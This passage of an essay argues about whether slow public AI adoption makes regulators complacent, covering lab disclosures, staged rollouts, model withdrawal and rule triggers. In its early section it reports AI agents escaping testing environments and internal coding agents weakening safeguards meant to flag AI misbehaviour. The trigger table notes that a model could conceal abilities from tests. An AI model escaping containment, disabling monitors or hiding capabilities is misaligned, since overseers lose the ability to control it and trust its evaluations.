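This part of the complacency argument has the best evidence behind it. But that evidence is available because the labs published it, and an official who read their reports would not have been lulled. Publication is mostly voluntary, however. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and developers' safeguards, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to take part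 of that judgement on trust. OpenAI has proposed that all labs publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development.

Some overseers have already acted on events that no customer saw, before ordinary people started using the kind of AI agents involved. In November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI had disclosed in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

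### Attackers and armed forces

Criminals can adopt a tool as soon as it works because they don't need approval from a compliance department. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop (2026). The agency noticed the rise within about two months, though it would not have shown up in national averages for AI use at work. The agency also said that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. In this case oversight was alert, and organisations were slow to follow advice they already had.

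Armed forces also adopt AI for reasons unrelated to its popularity with consumers. Newsweek (2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during its war with Iran. Officials know about a system that their own government runs. The obstacle to oversight here is secrecy, which would be just as strong if every office worker in the country used AI.

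### When unused capability arrives at once

Suppose a capability exists for a year but few people use it, and then a company turns it on for everyone. After a calm year, regulators would see millions of people start using it within a week, though nobody had watched it at that scale.

ChatGPT's router and Google's AI Overviews both produced sudden, documented rises in use. The rest of the case is inference. Neither change seems to have surprised regulators with a serious new harm, and OpenAI undid the router change four months later for its own reasons.

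Use can also surge without a new default. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's employees kept using ChatGPT for most of their work for months after Codex's public release, and through August 2025 the average employee spent less than 10% of their tokens on Codex. Engineers had moved most of their use to Codex by December. Lawyers, finance staff and recruiters followed around April 2026 and switched much faster. By June, the average employee spent more than 85% of their tokens on Codex.

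The same thing may be starting among OpenAI's business customers. The number of lawyers using Codex each week grew 108-fold between February and the summer of 2026, while the number of engineers grew fivefold. A rise from 50 lawyers to 5,400 would be 108-fold, so this doesn't mean most lawyers use it. Codex also improved during that time, so some of the new users were probably responding to new abilities rather than catching up with old ones.

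An invented example shows why a surge in use could be dangerous. A feature has a dangerous fault that appears once in two million uses. In its first year, enthusiasts use it a million times, so the fault has only about a 39% chance of appearing. Then a change of default brings 50 million uses in a week, and the fault appears about 25 times before anyone has studied it.

Enthusiasts are also a poor guide to how AI affects other people. In Anthropic's survey, those who used AI daily at work and at home were more often young, male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds liked to try technology early, compared with 30% of the public. A year of their experience might provide no evidence of how a chatbot affects a confused 80-year-old or a lonely child.

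Companies can deal with much of this by first turning a feature on for a random 1% of users, which lets them see how ordinary people use it at a manageable scale and turn it off quickly if needed. These trials help regulators only if the company tells them what it found. The danger comes from spread that is slow and then sudden, and a rule requiring staged releases would address it even if nobody wanted AI to spread faster.

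### Taking a model away

Habit also makes it harder for overseers to get people to stop using a model that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI needed six months to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT after the model's fans objected. OpenAI wasn't withdrawing it as a public danger, and people might give up a model more readily if it were proven dangerous. But they might also dispute the proof, especially if they had always found the model pleasant to use.

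In late 2025, Anthropic asked Americans how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Roughly a quarter said it would be significant, including about a fifth of the 56% who worried about dependence and about a third of the 44% who didn't. Losing a single model would matter less, since most people could switch to another.

The heaviest users of an agent are the people best placed to notice that it is misbehaving, but they would also lose the most by switching it off. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical.

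OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 is a useful test of how withdrawal works inside a lab. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August, it began moving work on its Astra model into more secure environments because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the computing power researchers used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, but use for other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the reduction. The company could restrict a model almost overnight, but its researchers soon shifted to other models. Consumers who lost one chatbot would probably do the same, which would help if the fault were peculiar to that chatbot but not much if its rivals shared it.

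Slow spread helps regulators, because fewer people and businesses come to depend on the model. The worst case for a regulator is a fault that takes years to appear in a model people have built their work around. Anthropic has proposed that governments should have the power to block or recall dangerous AI systems. A recall could work for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

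### Rules that don't wait for users

Low use can make regulators complacent only if they are waiting for use to rise before they act. California requires the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, before any customer has them. The table compares four things that could trigger a rule.

| What triggers the rule | When it takes effect | How a dangerous system could escape it |
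|---|---|---|
| Number of users | After wide adoption | A lab, an army or a criminal gang uses it privately |
| Developer's revenue | Once the company is large | A well-funded lab sells little and keeps its best models to itself |
| Computing used in training | Before release | A better method needs less computing |
| Measured capability | As soon as tests detect it | The tests miss the ability, or the model conceals it |

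A revenue threshold still depends indirectly on adoption, because revenue comes from customers. It works today because the labs with the strongest models also have many customers. A capability threshold is closest to what people fear. OpenAI used one when it restricted Astra in August, but it wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided how to respond. A regulator would need its own testers, or at least the right to see the company's results.

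Legislators still have to pass such rules, and they could have no reason to if the public is complacent. In Anthropic's survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make the decisions. People who used AI every day at work and at home were less worried than everyone else and less keen to slow it down, but 74% of them also wanted the government involved.
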